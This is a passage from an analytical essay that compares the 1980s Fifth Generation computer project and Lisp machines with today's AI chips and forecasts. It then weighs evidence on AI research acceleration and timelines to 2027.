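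Without the Fifth Generation project, expert systems would probably still have boomed, then crashed when they proved brittle and expensive to maintain. The boom and the crash might have been smaller, especially in the United States and Britain, where fear of Japan had prompted public spending, but it is hard to say by how much.

### Why ordinary processors won

Lisp machines were better than ordinary computers at running Lisp. A variable in Lisp can hold a number, a word or a list, and its type may not be known until the program runs. An ordinary processor therefore needs extra instructions to check that two values are numbers before adding them. A Lisp machine stored a few extra bits with each value to mark its type, and its hardware did the checking. Russell Noftsker, who ran Symbolics, claimed that programmers were ten times as productive on its machines. ICOT similarly gave its processors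 special instructions for KL1.

The trouble is that ordinary processors kept getting faster. Suppose a special machine is k times as fast as an ordinary one, and ordinary processors double in speed every T years. They need log₂(k) doublings to catch up, so the special machine's lead lasts:

T × log₂(k) years

As an illustration, if k is 8 and T is 1.5 years, ordinary processors need three doublings to catch up, so the lead lasts 4.5 years. But ordinary processors also improve while the machine is being designed. If the design takes three years, only 1.5 years of the lead remain when the machine goes on sale. If T is 4 years, the lead lasts 12 years, and 9 remain after the same design time.

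Price and delays also matter. If the special machine costs twice as much as an ordinary one, a buyer gets only four times the speed per dollar, so k is effectively 4. The table uses the same illustrative numbers.

| Ordinary speed doubles every | Price of special machine | Total lead | Left after a 3-year design | Left if it is also 2 years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | Same | 4.5 years | 1.5 years | None |
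| 1.5 years | Double | 3 years | None | None |
| 4 years | Same | 12 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| 4 years | Double | 8 years | 5 years | 3 years |

Symbolics had both problems. Its main model, the 3600, came out about a year late, and the machines meant to replace it were about two years late. In 1988 a 3600-series machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while a Sun that ran Lisp well enough for development started at $14,000 and could do other work too.

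The formula assumes that the special machine never improves. Its maker can release new versions, but each one needs a new design that someone has to pay for. Symbolics built only one or two thousand 3600s. By 1988 there were about 7,000 Lisp machines worldwide, and an industry newsletter joked uneasily that this might be more than the number of experienced Lisp programmers. Sun and Intel could spread their design costs over far more buyers. ICOT was worse off than Symbolics, since it designed five different final machines and had no real market for any of them. By 1999 a general-purpose DEC computer could emulate a Symbolics machine in software at about the speed of the original.

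### Are today's AI chips different?

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar specialised chips, which do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Ordinary processors seem unlikely to catch up with these chips as they did with Lisp machines, partly because ordinary processors now improve much more slowly. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth, 2021) puts their annual improvement in performance per dollar at 48% in the early 2000s and only 8% between 2008 and 2013. This lengthens the doubling time from about 1.8 years to 9, so an eightfold advantage would last 27 years instead of about 5.

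AI chips also sell in far larger numbers. Nvidia, the leading maker, reported $115 billion of data-centre sales in the year to January 2025, about a thousand times Symbolics's total in fiscal 1986 before adjusting for inflation. That revenue pays for many new designs. GPUs are also much less specialised than Lisp machines were. The same chip can run a chatbot, an image generator or a weather model, because all three mostly multiply large tables of numbers. If one kind of model goes out of fashion, the owner can use the chip for another.

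The main risk to an AI chip's value is now that a newer AI chip will make it obsolete. In 2025 Amazon cut the period over which it writes off some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development as a reason. Meta lengthened its own period to five and a half years that same year. If Amazon's estimate is more accurate, some buyers will lose money on their chips even though AI chips in general do well.

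A change of method proved more serious. While ICOT was building machines for logical inference, IBM was using statistics to recognize speech, estimating from large amounts of text which word was likely to come next. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. Statistical methods were mainstream in language research by about 1992, as ICOT was finishing its machines, and by the end of the decade ordinary personal computers could take dictation. Fast logical inference was of little use to these programs, which mostly calculated probabilities.

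Something similar could happen to today's chips, though their influence on research makes it less likely. *The Hardware Lottery* (Sara Hooker, 2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Researchers with access to thousands of GPUs will look for methods that run well on GPUs. This protects the chips for a while, but it could delay the discovery of a better method that needs different chips.

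Some chips are much more vulnerable than others to a change in AI methods. A GPU would probably remain useful for any new method that still relied on multiplying large tables of numbers. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced a chip that runs only transformers, the type of model behind nearly all current chatbots. It would be faster than a GPU at that job, but if researchers moved on from transformers, it couldn't run the new models.

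## What does the case say about today's forecasts of AI capability?

People who doubt today's AI forecasts often argue that AI researchers have promised too much before. They cite the Fifth Generation project as a clear example and conclude that people should discount similar promises now.

The project's planners were competent, and so were the Western experts who believed them. They could point to expert systems that companies paid for, and ICOT's first machine arrived roughly on schedule. But they couldn't tell from this evidence that logic programming wouldn't lead to a computer that converses. Today's AI also has useful products and confident experts, and both can exist years before a failure. Forecasters who can't explain how the situation in 2026 differs from that in 1983 should probably be less confident in their predictions for 2027.

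### What people forecast in the 1980s

Luke Muehlhauser (2016) checked how often AI had been oversold. Working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, he read several histories of the field and traced many famous predictions to their original sources. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The hype of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems that were expected to make money on narrow tasks.

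The collection of 65 forecasts he used includes only three published predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two and the AI scientist David Waltz made one. All three extended the trend in computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's, a method that had little to do with expert systems. If the collection is representative, the 1980s are a weak precedent for discounting forecasts of human-level AI, because hardly anyone was making such forecasts then.

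The Fifth Generation project fits this account less well than the American expert-system companies do. Moto-oka's promise of machines that would match human intelligence isn't among the three. Muehlhauser warned that the collection might be heavily biased towards forecasts that were easy to find, and a keynote in Japanese conference proceedings would have been easy to miss. But Moto-oka gave no test for when a machine had matched a human, and the committee's exact targets were for narrower tasks such as dictation.

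Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate the early record when they retell it. AI researchers did promise too much, but some of the best examples are partly invented. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article was careless elsewhere, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". The 95% speech target that popular accounts attribute to the Japanese committee is another such example.

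### How much does hype prove?

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a breakthrough is near. Suppose also that loud forecasts appear 90% of the time when one is near and 60% of the time when it isn't, since companies want investors either way. These numbers are only illustrative. When you hear loud forecasts, your 20% should become:

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

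The sceptics are right that hype proves little, but it still raised the probability that a breakthrough is near. Suppose that, after reading about the Fifth Generation project, you decide that loud forecasts appear 80% of the time even when no breakthrough is near. The probability then falls to 22%, which is still above the 20% you started with. More stories of failed hype can bring it closer to 20%, but not below, unless hype is rarer when a breakthrough is near than when one isn't. To go lower, you need other evidence, for example about the technology.

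History might also affect the 20% itself. AI had two earlier booms, and neither produced human-level AI. By Laplace's rule of succession, a crude rule, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after s successes in n attempts is (s + 1) / (n + 2), which here gives 1 in 4. The rule assumes you know nothing else about the subject, so nobody should take the figure seriously as a forecast, but it does show that two failures are only weak evidence that the next attempt will fail.

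The Fifth Generation project is also a biased example, since people cite it because it failed. Someone who picked MITI's successful chip project instead would conclude that the ministry's plans deserved trust. To learn how often forecasts fail, you have to choose the forecasts before you know how they turned out.

### McCarthy's review

John McCarthy, who invented Lisp and coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book in 1983, after visiting ICOT. He called building parallel machines for logic programming a straightforward engineering task and had little doubt that ICOT would manage it. He was much less hopeful about the plan to make computers reason intelligently from knowledge within ten years. The planners hadn't defined how intelligent the machines were supposed to be, and some of the goals, such as common sense, needed fundamental discoveries that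 "cannot be scheduled in advance". When he asked who at ICOT was working on common sense, he was told that no one was.

His forecast was close to what happened, and his method is more useful than lowering confidence in every prediction equally. He split the forecast into parts and asked whether each one extended methods that engineers already had or first required a new discovery. If he had halved his confidence in everything the Japanese promised, he would have been too doubtful about the machines and probably still too hopeful about the rest. Muehlhauser records that he made a similar distinction in 1977, when he said that AI needed both Einsteins and part of a Manhattan Project, "and you want the Einsteins first". He guessed that AI would take between five and 500 years.

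One good review is limited evidence of McCarthy's judgement. It is famous partly because it was right, so relying on it repeats the mistake of choosing the Fifth Generation because it failed. His record was mixed. According to Moravec, he had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Common sense was his own research field, so he was always likely to think it was what the Japanese project lacked. He also underestimated the engineering, since ICOT had to give up Prolog's automatic search to make its parallel machines work.

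The bigger difficulty is applying his test in advance. In 1982, a Prolog programmer could reasonably have thought that automatic dictation needed a discovery about how to represent meaning, but IBM's speech researchers already had a statistical method that needed more data and faster computers. Whether a goal seems to need a discovery can depend on whom you ask, so it's worth asking people who work on rival methods.

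### Right goals, wrong methods

Computers eventually did most of what the committee wanted. The dates below are approximate, especially for translation, because the committee never defined what it meant by 90% accuracy.

| Goal | When computers reached it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation with 10,000 words | 1997, with Dragon NaturallySpeaking | Statistics from recorded speech |
| Go at the level of a good club player | Around 2010 | Judging moves by playing out many random games |
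| Useful translation on most subjects | About 2016, when Google adopted neural networks | Networks trained on translated text |
| Conversation in everyday language | 2022, with ChatGPT | A network trained on huge amounts of text |

None of these relied on logic programming. The committee was wrong about the method and five to thirty years too early, but it was right that computers could do these things. Someone who concluded in 1993 that dictation by computer was impossible would have been proved wrong within four years.

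Gaines noticed a similar pattern in Frederic Withington's 1974 forecast. Withington predicted that computers of the 1980s would help people make operating decisions, which is a fair description of expert systems. He also expected them to use magnetic bubble memory, which lost to semiconductor memory. Gaines attributed this pattern to the fact that social needs change gradually, while the technology that meets them can change abruptly. He added that overall trends in computing had generally arrived well before the predicted dates.

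In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that forecasts of technology are usually "far too conservative" because people extend the past in a straight line, while technology tends to grow exponentially. He also thought that forecasters miss sudden changes, and so predict faster trains instead of aeroplanes.

### How accurate are recent forecasts?

Around the start of 2025, an organisation called AI Digest asked people to forecast that year's progress in AI, and 421 did. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared the median answers with the results:

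| | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with OpenAI's new o3 model | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
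| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were unusually bullish. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, most of their benchmark forecasts would have been less accurate if discounted for this optimism, and they underestimated revenue by almost half. They overestimated progress in software repair and how much the public would worry.

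These forecasts covered only one year, though, and they don't settle the argument about the longer term. People who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. Epoch AI also points out that benchmark tasks are tidier than real AI research, so a high score doesn't mean that AI can do a researcher's job.

### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. The group has been wrong in both directions within a year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. AI's actual effect on the speed of research was only 17% of the predicted effect.

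Then in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

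Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models independently, had sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks. Its central estimate was that the company was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits their figure of a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI.

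The measurement is uncertain, since other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from every developer gave 1.4, which implies an AI contribution of about 1.3 by the same calculation. Outsiders can't resolve this uncertainty because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

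Lifland and colleagues admit that their August model, on its most aggressive settings, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. They conclude that the model was wrong, and it probably was, but a measurement this surprising also has a fair chance of being wrong. They may have changed their views too much because of one report.

McCarthy's test helps to separate the parts of their forecast. It is fairly safe to predict that AI will do more of the coding and run more of the experiments in 2027, because that extends methods the companies already use. Many people are also working on this, which was not true of common sense at ICOT.

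The harder part is research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. One of the group's methods extends recent progress in research taste in a straight line, which gives a superhuman researcher by about the end of 2027. In the typical run of their main model that fits METR's figure, AI already has the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. For the forecast to come true, today's training methods must then improve AI's taste beyond that of the best researchers in the world. They may do so, but if the last part of that improvement needs a discovery, nobody can predict its date by extending a straight line.

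The group's other simple methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because several of them use recent data from the same company and none includes a check on whether a new idea is needed.

Some people expect AI's acceleration of AI research to compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if it does, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR, though not on that assessment, and came third in the 2025 forecasting survey, so her view deserves some weight. But nobody has yet observed such compounding for long, and a good record at forecasting benchmarks one year ahead is weak evidence that someone can predict it.

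AI could also speed up discovery, which McCarthy had no reason to consider in 1983. A missing idea would then come sooner, but forecasters still couldn't predict when.

### Why Google found no speed-up

In the same month that METR finished its work at Anthropic, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. AI was automating parts of the work, but people were still involved.

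Google and METR could both be right, since they looked at different companies. A company can also automate a lot of coding without going much faster overall. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole process speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose AI makes coding ten times as fast. Research as a whole would then run 1.8 times as fast if coding takes up half of the research time, but only 1.2 times as fast if it takes up a fifth. The rest of the time might go to waiting for experiments to finish or deciding what to try next. A forecaster therefore needs to know which parts of research are still slow, as well as how much AI already does.

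A few weeks later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more excited. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he calls recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The article uses the term loosely, for AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. The lab might also have changed in those few weeks. But each statement makes a good impression where it appeared, "no acceleration" in a safety report and "self-improvement" in an interview, so neither should count for as much as a published measurement.

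### What is unlike 1982

Forecasters now have trends to work from. METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that this length had historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. He had seen good arguments that progress in 2025 would be even faster, with the length reaching eight hours by August, but this did not happen.

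ICOT also had a measured trend, but faster inference didn't bring dictation or translation. A trend helps only if the thing it measures leads to the goal, and there is some doubt about that today as well. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what task length would amount to fully automated coding, or whether any finite length would. Still, METR's tasks resemble programmers' work, whereas ICOT measured its machines' speed by having them join two lists, which is a long way from holding a conversation.

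Today's systems are also far more general. R1 could only configure computers, and the Japanese committee expected to need separate systems for dictation, translation and Go. A single model can now translate a contract, fix a program and explain a joke. Models have learned much of the everyday knowledge that McCarthy found missing at ICOT by training on large amounts of text, so forecasts no longer depend on discovering how to supply it.

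Many more people also pay for AI now than in the mid-1980s. According to Epoch AI, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025. The best estimate of the whole AI industry's revenue in the mid-1980s is around $400 million a year.

AI sales can still fall short of forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records an October report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections. It also lists a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people had to review everything the agents wrote. Customers are paying for what AI can do now, which is decent evidence that it is useful but much weaker evidence about whether it can replace the people who still check its work.
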